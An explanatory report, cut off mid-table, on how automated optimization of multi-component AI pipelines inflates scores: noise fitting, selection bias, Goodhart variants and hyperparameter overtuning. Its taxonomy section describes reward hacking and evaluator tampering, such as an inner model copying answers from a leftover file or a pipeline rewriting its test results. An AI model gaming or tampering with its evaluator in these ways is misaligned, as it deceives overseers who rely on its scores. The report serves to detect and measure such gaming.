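# Metric gaming found by automated optimization of multi-component AI systems

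## How a pipeline is optimized, and four ways its score can rise without better work

Many AI systems combine several parts, such as one or more language models, the prompts that instruct them, a search component that fetches documents, outside tools, and ordinary code that connects them. Such a system is called a pipeline, or a multi-component or compound AI system. Engineers used to tune pipelines entirely by hand, reading through failures and adjusting prompts and settings. Increasingly, a program does the tuning by changing the parts, measuring each version on a set of test cases, and keeping the version that scores best. Metric gaming is a rise in that score without a matching improvement in the work the designers wanted done. It can result from luck, an oversight in a grading script, or a model opening a file that contains the answers.

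### A document-review pipeline

Suppose a company wants every incoming contract checked against its purchasing policy. A retriever (a search component) finds the policy passages relevant to each contract. A prompt combines the contract and those passages with an instruction to list every clause that breaks the policy, quote it and give the reason. A language model writes the findings. A checker, a short piece of ordinary code, checks that each quotation appears in the contract and sends the answer back for another try if one does not. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes pipelines in production use for this sort of work. Human contract reviewers supplied the reference answers for them, which stated whether a clause broke the rules, which words were at fault, and why.

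*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents any multi-component AI system as a graph. Each node performs one operation, such as a model call or a retrieval step, and the edges carry outputs from node to node. A node has numerical parameters (a model's weights, or the temperature setting that controls how random its output is) and textual ones, chiefly prompts. Some optimization methods change only these parameters, while others also add, remove and rewire nodes. In much recent work, the language model stays fixed, but all the code and text around it, which researchers call the harness, may change. The model inside the pipeline is called the inner model.

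### The outer search, step by step

The outer search is the automated process that changes a pipeline, scores each version and keeps the best. For the document-review pipeline, it might start with a simple first version and 40 contracts in which lawyers have already marked the problems. The first version handles 28 of the 40 correctly, a score of 70 percent.

A proposer, the part of the search that generates changes, now suggests an edit. Some proposers change settings at random, while others fit a statistical model to past scores and try the most promising setting. Many recent ones are language models that receive the failed cases and write a new prompt or new code. Suppose one of these finds several missed automatic-renewal clauses and adds a line about them to the prompt. The search runs the edited pipeline on all 40 contracts, the grading code counts 31 correct, and the search keeps the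 edit. The next proposal raises the number of retrieved policy passages from five to twenty. The count drops to 29, so the search discards that edit and continues from the version that scored 31.

Real searches differ mostly in what the proposer can use and in the rule for keeping a change. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the proposer is a coding agent that can open the source code, scores and execution logs of every earlier candidate, and a typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Wahi applies a change only after it passes mechanical checks and review by a language model, and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. *HarnessFlow* (2026) lets the search build on any earlier candidate and picks the highest-scoring one at the end.

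All these rules depend on a noisy measurement, because language models give varying answers to the same input and the test cases are only a sample of the cases that matter. On 40 contracts drawn at random, the score of a pipeline with a true success rate of 70 percent has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, roughly the size of the improvement from 28 to 31. More contracts would reduce the noise, but each one requires several model calls for every candidate. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) treats this constraint as the defining difficulty of the task, because the optimizer has to separate real improvement from noise with a limited number of evaluations.

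### Training, validation and held-out data

Careful developers divide the cases into three sets. The proposer may study everything in the training set, including the inputs, the correct answers and the record of what went wrong. The validation set is for choosing between candidates. The held-out set, often called the test set, is not used to make any choice, and the reported score should come from it.

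Ursekar and colleagues enforce the division by controlling what the optimizer sees from each set. For the development cases, their name for training data, it receives individual outcomes and full execution traces. For the validation cases, it receives only a total score and may run the whole set at most four times. The held-out cases stay on a separate server until the optimizer has named its final candidate. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) take the further precaution of sharing no source articles between their 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 held-out tasks, so answers copied from the training material don't help on the held-out tasks.

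Some searches don't separate training data from validation data. In the *Meta-Harness* design, a single search set both informs the proposer and ranks the candidates, and a separate test set is kept for the end. Held-out data can also gradually stop being held out. Wahi checks the held-out pass rate after each round and warns when the training rate climbs but the held-out rate does not. This monitoring is sensible, but an engineer who uses the warning to decide when to stop has begun to use the held-out set for selection.

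### The proxy score and the intended quality

The company wants its document-review pipeline to catch the bad clauses in next year's contracts and raise few false alarms. A search can't maximize that directly, so it maximizes a proxy score, here the share of 40 old contracts on which some grading procedure accepts the pipeline's findings. The evaluator is everything that produces this score: the contracts, the lawyers' labels, the code that parses the pipeline's output, any automatic tests, and often a language-model judge, which is a language model that grades another system's output.

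An inaccurate proxy does harm only when its errors favor some candidates over others. If a lenient judge adds five points to every candidate's score, the ranking stays the same and the search picks the same version. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order the true objective would give. It reserves the term "reward hacking" for optimization that raises the proxy while the true objective gets worse. Metric gaming also includes cases where the score rises by luck or while the quality of the work stays flat.

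All of this can happen without any component representing the evaluator's weakness. Wahi observes in the same paper that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on the evaluator's mistakes.

### Four kinds of metric gaming

*Noise fitting* is a score gain that comes from chance features of the sample used for scoring. The search tries sixty wordings of the review prompt, all equally good, and keeps the one that happens to score highest on these 40 contracts.

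In *benchmark specialization*, the pipeline does improve on the kind of data in one benchmark, but the improvement does not carry over to the wider task. All 40 contracts follow one supplier's template, and the search finds a prompt that tells the model to look for renewal terms in section 9. The prompt works on every contract from that supplier but on few others.

*Evaluator exploitation* is a rise in the score that comes from a systematic error in how the score is computed, without any change to the evaluator. For example, the judge gives higher marks to explanations that contain certain stock legal phrases. The search settles on a prompt that puts those phrases into every explanation, so the score rises, but the pipeline catches no more bad clauses than before.

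*Evaluator tampering* is a gain in score that comes from altering the evaluator or reading its answers. For example, the inner model has access to files, and an earlier run left the lawyers' answers in the same folder. The pipeline copies those answers and gets a perfect score.

What tells the four apart is the check that makes the gain go away.

| Kind | The gain disappears with | The gain survives |
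|---|---|---|
| Noise fitting | fresh samples from the same source | isolation of the evaluator |
| Benchmark specialization | data from elsewhere in the wider task | fresh samples from the same source |
| Evaluator exploitation | a repaired or independent evaluator | fresh samples and other data, for as long as the evaluator stays the same |
| Evaluator tampering | isolation of the evaluator | fresh samples and other data, if their answers are within reach too |

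The evaluator should be isolated first, because tampering can look like noise fitting. A pipeline that copies from a leftover answer file will lose its advantage on new contracts, just as one that fit noise would, because the file covers only the old ones. Isolating the evaluator means putting the answers and the scoring code where neither the proposer nor the pipeline can reach them. Ursekar and colleagues do this by running each candidate in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted access, and letting the optimizer write only to the harness. An instruction not to look at the answers would be a much weaker barrier.

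It is hard to get fresh samples from the same source. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the difference between an image classifier's old and new test scores into three parts. The adaptivity gap, which corresponds to noise fitting, arises because people tuned the model on the old test set. The distribution gap, where specialization would show, arises because the new data differ systematically from the old, however carefully they are collected. The rest is random sampling error. Recht and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to separate the two gaps for a single model, so they compare many models from different years. If tuning on the old test set caused the drop, later models should lose more on the new one, because they had been tuned more on the old. Sampling error can be calculated. At 95 percent confidence, it is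 at most about one percentage point either way with 10,000 images, and about fourteen with 40 contracts.

How far the "other data" should differ depends on what the pipeline is meant to do. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of generality and gives a suitable held-out set for each. A system for one fixed distribution of cases needs only unseen cases from that distribution. A system for one task under changing conditions needs cases from a shifted distribution. A system for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs unseen tasks, and a fully general one needs unseen domains. Whether specialization counts as metric gaming therefore depends on what the system is claimed to do. A prompt that works only on one supplier's template is adequate if the company buys only from that supplier, but selling the same prompt as a general contract reviewer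 would make it a case of metric gaming.

Detecting evaluator exploitation requires a different grader. Lumer and colleagues rescore their optimized prompts with a judge from another model family, which is inexpensive and catches the original judge's quirks but not biases that both judges share. Human experts are a stronger check, though they also only approximate the intended quality. It is important to change the grader and the data separately, because a new benchmark usually has its own scoring code, and a gain that disappears there could have come from either specialization or exploitation.

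Real cases can combine these kinds. For example, a search might raise the document-review score by 12 points, of which 7 remain on fresh contracts from the same supplier, 5 on other suppliers' contracts, and 2 after human experts replace the judge. This could mean that 5 points came from noise fitting, 2 from specialization, 3 from exploitation and 2 from real improvement. But even with a thousand contracts, each score would be uncertain by about three points either way, so few studies could support such a precise division. Other cases are borderline. A proposer that copies answers from the training set into the prompt is not tampering, because it was allowed to read them. The gain vanishes on fresh samples, so it belongs with noise fitting, although the mechanism is memorization rather than luck.

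The four categories used here are a working scheme, not an established taxonomy, and published schemes differ. Wahi sorts failures into judge bias, faults in the harness or metric, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking. Wang and colleagues sort by what is attacked, from surface features of an answer to the environment where scoring takes place. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate systems that satisfy the letter of a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, and they describe their categories as somewhat overlapping. Sorting by the check that removes the gain is practical because experimenters can rescore on new data or with a new grader and report the result.

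### Two questions for the evidence

When an exploit raises a pipeline's score without better work, either the outer search or an inner model may have found it. The outer search may have come across it by chance, by keeping high-scoring versions, while the inner model merely followed its prompt. Or the inner model may have found it while working on a single case, for example by opening the answer file, and the search then kept the version that made this easy. These cases need different remedies, since more validation data does not stop a model from opening an answer file it can access.

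The other question is whether finding an exploit turns the whole system into an optimizer that pursues the score in its own right, or whether the result is ordinary overfitting. People ask this because *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed building advanced AI as many bounded services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Part of the proposal's appeal for safety is that a collection of services need not act like one agent. If automated tuning regularly turned collections of limited parts into systems that pursue a goal nobody gave them, much of that appeal would be lost. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior need further study.

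## Theory: what picking the best of many candidates does to a score

An outer search scores many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Selecting this way makes the winning score too high on average, even if the evaluator is fair and no candidate exploits anything. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. Its size depends on how many candidates compete, how many test cases there are, and how much the candidates really differ.

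### The best of 100 equal candidates

Suppose the company with the document-review pipeline now has 100 marked contracts, and a search produces 100 versions of the pipeline, each of which would get 70 percent of contracts right in the long run. On a particular set of 100 contracts, a version's score differs from 70 percent by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 81.5 percent, which is 11.5 points higher than it would average on new contracts.

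The multiplier, 2.5 here, grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.0 for 4 candidates to about 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 1,000. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the bias takes four times as many cases. The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on A/B tests, derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their averages.

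The 11.5-point figure holds if the versions' errors are independent, as they would be if each version were scored on its own 100 contracts. A search normally scores every version on the same contracts, which reduces the bias. An easy sample raises all the scores together without changing the ranking, so a version can win by luck only through error specific to it. If any two versions differ on 10 of the 100 contracts, with one right and the other wrong, this specific error has a standard deviation of 2.2 points instead of 4.6, and the winner looks about 5.6 points better than the average version instead of 11.5.

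Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this overlap in loops where a language model rewrites its own instruction. The error in a rewrite's measured gain has one part shared by all rewrites of the same instruction and another specific to that rewrite. The specific part made up roughly 44 to 60 percent of the error's variance.

### How much of the winner's gain is real

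Candidates usually differ in quality. Suppose their true pass rates vary around 70 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are again independent with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Each measured score is M = G + E, where G is the true pass rate and E is the error. G has a variance of 4 and E has a variance of 21, so M has a variance of 25.

If a candidate scores some number of points above average, how many of them should one expect to be real? For normal distributions the answer is a fixed fraction, the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since E is unrelated to G, the covariance is just the variance of G. Writing s for the spread of true quality and e for the standard error, the fraction is

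s² / (s² + e²) = 4 / 25 = 0.16.

This is the shrinkage factor, and it applies to the winner too because the search picks the winner using only M. Measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 100 scores about 12.5 points above average. Of these, 2 points (0.16 × 12.5) are real and the other 10.5 are luck.

The search also misses better candidates. The truly best of the 100 is about 5 points above average, so picking by score gives up 3 of those 5 points. *Valuing Winners* separates this loss from the error in the winner's estimated score, because someone who only wants the best candidate cares about the wrong pick, while the estimation error matters for forecasting results. Testing on more cases reduces both. With 1,000 contracts, the winner would look 6.2 points better than average, and 4.1 of those points would be real.

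Hu and Tang derive the same factor for loops that keep a change whenever it scores better, and they tested the consequences on small Qwen models. In each round the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. A held-out set of 600 cases gave a good estimate of true accuracy. When the loop used 16 cases to choose between versions, the final version's score on those cases exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 cases the excess was 1 to 5 points. On one task, classifying bank customers' questions, the 16-case loops showed a gain of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy barely changed.

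In these loops, only 4 to 39 percent of proposals after the first rewrite improved on the version they would replace, a problem that the example of 100 candidates leaves out. When most proposals are harmful, a disproportionate share of the accepted ones scored well by luck. For example, if a loop accepts a rewrite that is truly 4.6 points worse, measured with a standard error of 4.6 points, the measured gain is too high by 7 points on average. The log then shows an average improvement of about 2.4 points where there was a loss of 4.6. Researchers on hyperparameter search use the term "overtuning" for a search that settles on a configuration truly worse than one it had already found.

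A candidate with an inflated score can still be a good choice, though. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, a prompt optimizer in which a language model reads failures and rewrites the instructions. With 16 validation cases, GEPA's own score rose by 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. With 256 cases, the two figures were nearly equal, but the real gain was no larger. The number of evaluations was fixed, so GEPA could search about ten times as much with the smaller set, which apparently made up for the noisier choices.

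Correcting an inflated reported score is much easier than improving the choice of candidate. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, and none reliably beat keeping whatever scored better. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 untouched cases removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues for instead estimating the performance to expect on fresh data from running the whole tuning procedure again and deploying whatever it returns. Its method takes the shortlist left at the end of a search and repeatedly splits a separate pool of cases in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to grade the result.

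### Choosing the next candidate from past scores

So far, the list of candidates was fixed before any scoring took place. In that case, the worst error grows very slowly with the length of the list. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, begins with the standard argument. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one candidate's score on n cases is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k candidates is off by that much is at most k times as large. For 5,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, this gives an error of at most 2.8 points for 50 candidates and 3.5 points for 5,000 candidates.

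Most outer searches use the scores so far to decide what to try next, so they have no such list. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. Hoeffding's inequality requires a candidate chosen independently of the test cases, but a candidate built from earlier scores on those cases depends on them.

The slides *(Not) Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* illustrate the danger with random data. In the example, coin flips determine the correct answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and an analyst submits 100 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 62 percent, which is ordinary selection bias. The analyst then discards every list that scored 50 percent or less and combines the rest by taking their majority answer to each question. Each remaining list matches slightly more than half the answers on this set, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a score of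 about 72 percent. With 1,000 random lists, the best single list reaches about 66 percent and the majority vote about 97 percent. On new coin flips, all of these lists would score about 50 percent.

For yes-or-no prediction, the worst-case error is of order √(k/n) after k adaptive queries, but of order √(log k / n) for a fixed list. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that the danger is smaller when each case has many possible answers. Ordinary searches are also far from the worst case. A prompt optimizer that merges features of several high-scoring candidates resembles the majority vote, but it isn't designed to extract the answers, and most of its edits have some reason behind them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers an explanation, related to the shared contracts above, for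 why popular benchmarks remained informative after years of reuse: the models people submit make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than the count suggests.

### Bounds from short descriptions

A search may look at thousands of scores and still end up with something simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, turn this into a guarantee by counting the possible end products instead of the steps. Before anyone looks at the validation set, fix a finite set of descriptions, for example all texts of at most 32 tokens. Also fix a procedure that turns each description into a working system without consulting the validation set. However adaptive the search was, its description must be one of these, and the system built from it belongs to a list that existed beforehand. The union bound applies again. With probability at least 1 −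 δ, every system on the list has a validation score within

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

of its true score, where N is the number of descriptions and n the number of validation cases. Each extra bit of description doubles N, which adds only a constant inside the square root.

The guarantee covers the system rebuilt from the short description, not the original system the search produced. It is also loose. With 5,000 validation cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description gives a margin of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues point out that useful descriptions come from a much smaller set than all possible strings, so the real margin should be narrower. They also tested on research agents whether good strategies survive such compression.

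Their other bound limits what the search learns about the validation set. Each time the search submits a candidate, it receives only one bit: whether the candidate beat the best so far. Blum and Hardt's original ladder revealed more by releasing a rounded score, but only when a submission beat the previous best by a set margin.

The one-bit bound comes from counting the candidates the search could produce under every possible string of yes-or-no replies. Each string leads to one candidate, whatever the validation data contain, so these candidates again form a fixed list. A string that ends at the j-th improvement is determined by the positions of its yeses. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so a budget of T queries allows at most "T − 1 choose j − 1" such strings. Bertran and colleagues work through a case with 50 queries, at most 7 improvements and 5,000 validation cases.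 At the first improvement there is one possible string, and the 95 percent interval extends about 2.4 points either way. At the seventh there are about 14 million, and the interval extends about 4.7 points. These intervals hold for all the improvements at once. For plain accuracy scores, a sharper inequality narrows the intervals when accuracy is high. At 94 percent accuracy, the interval for the seventh improvement extends about 2.5 points below the measured score and 2.0 above it.

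The numbers are good, but pipeline developers often won't be able to use them. With 40 contracts instead of 5,000 validation cases, the same formula gives a margin of 27 points either way at the first improvement and 53 at the seventh. The experimenter must also fix the budgets for queries and improvements in advance, because choosing them after seeing the run would invalidate the count. Finally, the search must have no other source of information about the validation cases. *Meta-Harness* breaks this condition because its proposer reads full logs from the same cases that rank the candidates. A language model that had seen the benchmark during training would also break it.

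### Errors that more test cases do not remove

Each of these bounds compares a score on a finite sample with the score the same evaluator would give on unlimited data. If the evaluator is wrong, the two scores can agree and both be misleading.

The earlier example could also include a judge that favors some versions of the pipeline for reasons unrelated to quality. If this favoritism has a standard deviation of 2 points across versions, the same as true quality, then even with unlimited contracts, which remove the random error, the shrinkage factor rises only to 4 / (4 + 4), or one half. The best of 100 versions then looks 7.1 points better than average, but only half of that advantage is real. Held-out contracts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same judge would score them and confirm all 7.1 points. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs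 a more extreme case, in which a predictive model is accurate on past data and the analyst splits the sample properly, but the option the model rates highest achieves nothing because choosing it moves the system into a region where the model is wrong.

Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, covers all of these cases. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise (the winner's curse). *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to correct, because Bayesian shrinkage handles it. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those where people checked the measure. For example, a judge that is reliable on ordinary contract reviews may be unreliable on the strange ones that a long search produces.

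In *causal* Goodhart, someone intervenes on a feature that merely accompanied quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned judge may come to reward length, and optimizing against it yields longer answers that are no more informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which is causal if the teacher is the one relying on the grades and adversarial if the teacher is a separate agent responding to somebody else's use of them. A pipeline that rewrites its own test results could likewise be either variant, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

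The distribution of an evaluator's errors matters as much as their average size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the measure becomes less informative as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the best-scoring candidates are mostly those with huge errors, and among them a higher score can go with lower quality. Their rough rule for such errors is that, with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. A grading bug that awards full marks to a few strange outputs is an error of this kind. It barely affects the evaluator's average accuracy, so a routine check against human labels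 could easily miss it.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Designers can optimize against a flawed evaluator by training a model's weights, by drawing several outputs and returning the one the evaluator scores highest, or by revising a prompt that the system keeps using. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi puts the three methods into one framework. Each method turns a starting policy (the probabilities of the system's possible outputs) into a new one. The *proxy gap* of a policy is its average proxy score minus its average true quality, with both on the same scale. Wahi uses the framework to study how large a gap each method can reach under a given budget.

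One natural guess is that a method is safer if it stays closer to the starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to give the outputs that the new one produces. For best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and returns the top scorer, there is a simple formula:

log n − (n − 1)/n.

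Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. Picking the best of n draws multiplies that output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the log of this factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u. For the selected output, log u averages −1/n, so the log of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula above. This is 1.4 for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Many papers used the formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable and n is small enough that repeats are rare.

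The bound applies to drawing many outputs from one fixed model. It would also apply to an outer search that drew whole pipelines independently from a fixed proposer, but it would limit only which pipelines get chosen. A pipeline that the proposer often suggests may still behave very differently from the original. Once the proposer learns from earlier scores, the draws are no longer independent and the bound doesn't apply.

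Even a correct bound on distance gives limited protection. Wahi shows that the proxy gap can change by at most M·√(d/2), where d is the divergence and M is the width of the range of possible evaluator errors. If d is calculated with the best-of-n formula, this limit exceeds M from 20 draws onward. It then adds no information, because the change can never exceed M anyway.

Distance also doesn't rank methods by how vulnerable they are. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a proxy that gives full marks to the second. A large shift in the probabilities, to 70, 15 and 15 percent (a divergence of 0.28), lowers the proxy gap from 33 points to 15. A tiny shift, to 33, 40 and 27 percent (a divergence of 0.013), raises it to 40. The direction of the change matters more here than its size. If one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst possible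 gap must be at least as large, which does give a ranking. But a search over the larger set may never find the worst policy, and training, selection and prompting may not be nested in this way.

Another of Wahi's examples has five outputs and two faulty proxies. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the more overrated of the two comes up once in 200 draws. Proxy B overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. Calculating best-of-n selection with these numbers gives the following averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

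| Outputs drawn | Score on proxy A | True quality under A | Score on proxy B | True quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, selection helps at first, so someone who tested it with eight draws would conclude that the proxy works well. By 100 draws, true quality is lower than with no selection, because a batch has a 39 percent chance of containing the one-in-200 output, which always wins when present. Proxy B has no safe early phase, because the flaw lies in the system's ordinary behavior.

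Wahi's stand-in for prompting can only tilt the probabilities in one direction or its opposite, and only up to a limit. This restriction helps with proxy A, where true quality still ends at 0.60, but with proxy B true quality ends at 0.04. A short, easy-to-read prompt edit may therefore do as much harm as a much more flexible method if a limited change is enough to exploit the evaluator's mistake. The example is a calculation on invented numbers, so it can't show how often real evaluators resemble A or B.

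### What the theory leaves open

The formulas need quantities that a developer rarely knows before running a search. For example, shrinkage depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Hu and Tang show that a loop can estimate the shrinkage factor from its own case-by-case scores as it runs, but with 16 cases the estimate from a single run is imprecise. The worst case for adaptive reuse is severe, but heavily reused benchmarks have mostly remained reliable. The simple model of selection bias gives only a rough forecast for real optimizers. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, Hu and Tang observed 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. For MIPROv2, which searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points on one task, but the actual overstatement was 5.5.

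Systematic error is even harder to predict. A developer would have to know how many reachable candidates trigger a flaw in the evaluator and how much the flaw raises each one's score, and a developer who knew that would fix the evaluator. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured. The longest record of measurements comes from hyperparameter search, where the parts are simple and researchers can rescore thousands of candidates on fresh data.

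## Experiments on hyperparameter optimization

Training sets a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as how fast the weights change or how deep a decision tree may grow. Hyperparameter optimization searches over these settings. To score a configuration (a complete set of values), the program trains a model with it and measures the model's error on validation data. None of the searches in this section uses a language model, and the simplest ones don't use earlier scores to choose later configurations. They still overfit the validation score, usually slightly but sometimes enough to erase all of the search's gains.

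Grid search tries every combination of hyperparameter values from a fixed list, random search draws combinations at random, and Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model of past scores to choose the next combination. The validation score can come from a single holdout set or from cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five models, each without a different part, and averages their errors on the parts left out. This score is less noisy than one from a single holdout set, but it requires five training runs instead of one.

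### Validation error falls while test error rises

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, gave the first clear demonstration of overfitting in hyperparameter optimization. They used an artificial classification problem, for which they could generate as much test data as they liked, and drew 1,000 data sets of 64 points each. On each one, an optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. Averaged over the data sets, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the optimizer had begun to fit the hyperparameters to chance features of each 64-point sample.

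To test whether this matters on real data, they compared two versions of one classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version has two hyperparameters, one of which controls how quickly the similarity between two cases falls with distance. The flexible version has a separate control of this kind for each input feature, up to 60 in all. Setting all these controls to the same value reproduces the simple version, so the flexible version's best possible result is at least as good. Yet the flexible version had a significantly lower test error on only one data set, and the simple version did better on most of the others. On eight of the 13, the flexible version had the better average cross-validation score but the worse average test error. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training cases, the flexible version's test error was 22.8 percent, against 16.7 percent for the simple version.

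Cawley and Talbot also showed how this overfitting can distort published comparisons. Some researchers chose hyperparameters once, using all their data, before splitting the data for testing. Compared with choosing hyperparameters separately within each split, this made the error look lower on all 13 data sets, by as much as 1.2 percentage points on breast-cancer data. Three competing classifiers differed by only about 0.2 points on the same data when tested properly. A second common shortcut improved apparent performance most when the method for choosing hyperparameters was noisiest, which biased comparisons toward the least reliable methods.

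### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

A hyperparameter search can overestimate how well its selected configuration performs, and it can also select the wrong configuration. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines a separate measure for each problem. Both measures use the incumbent, the configuration with the lowest validation error so far.

*Meta-overfitting* is the incumbent's test error minus its validation error. *Overtuning* is the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point. To compare different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement that the search had in hand at any time:

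relative overtuning = (T_now − T_best) / (T_first − T_best)

Here T_now is the current incumbent's test error, T_best is the lowest test error of any incumbent so far, and T_first is the test error of the first configuration. A value of 0 means the search lost none of its improvement in test error, and 1 means it lost all of it. A value above 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe, means the search ended with a configuration worse than the first one.

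Two invented runs show that either problem can occur without the other. In both, every new configuration has a lower validation error than the one before, so each becomes the incumbent.

| Error in percent | First configuration | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, validation | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Run A, test | 33 | 28 | 25 |
| Run B, validation | 30 | 26 | 24 |
| Run B, test | 30 | 22 | 24 |

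Run A has 5 points of meta-overfitting but no overtuning, because every replacement lowered the test error. Run B has no meta-overfitting, because the third configuration's validation and test errors are equal. But the search replaced the second configuration, whose test error was 22 percent, with one at 24 percent, so overtuning is 2 points and relative overtuning is 2 / (30 − 22), or 0.25. This happened because, by chance, the second configuration's validation error was four points higher than its test error.

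A developer cannot tell from either measure whether the search was worth running. Schneider and colleagues give the example of someone who tries a single configuration, which makes overtuning impossible, and gets a test error of 35 percent. Someone else tries ten configurations, passes through one with a test error of 20 percent and ends with one at 22 percent. The second person has overtuned by 2 percentage points but still has a much better model than the first.

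### How often searches overtune

To measure overtuning, researchers need test scores for configurations that a normal search would never evaluate on test data. Schneider and colleagues found these scores in seven published collections of tuning runs, which include both validation and test performance for each configuration. The models range from linear models and decision trees to deep neural networks, and the runs contain from about 29 to 62,208 configurations. All the runs were random searches or complete grids, and a grid can be treated as a random search by replaying its configurations in random order.

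About 60 percent of the analyzed runs showed no overtuning, and relative overtuning was below 0.1 in about 70 percent. Overtuning was severe in about 10 percent, where the search ended with a configuration worse than the first one it tried.

These percentages leave out about 38.5 percent of runs, those in which the search improved the test score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues excluded them because the denominator of relative overtuning is then close to zero and the ratio means little. The severe cases are therefore about 6 percent of all runs. The share of searches that did harm could be higher, because the excluded runs include any in which no later configuration beat the first on test data, and some of those searches may have switched to a worse one.

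The amount of overtuning also varies widely between the collections. FCNet, which covers small neural networks on four regression data sets, shows almost no overtuning, although its runs are the longest. In two other collections, with a few hundred configurations per run, more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15 percent did so severely. The number of configurations therefore doesn't predict the risk well without some knowledge of how noisy the scores are.

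In all seven collections, the validation and test scores use the same metric on data from the same source. The losses therefore come from fitting noise, and this design couldn't detect evaluator exploitation.

### What changes the risk

One of the seven collections came from an experiment that systematically varied several conditions. It contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten two-class data sets. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how each condition affects the odds of any overtuning. The model's coefficients convert into the following multipliers on those odds.

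| Change | Odds of any overtuning multiply by |
|---|---|
| 5,000 cases for tuning instead of 500 | 0.53 |
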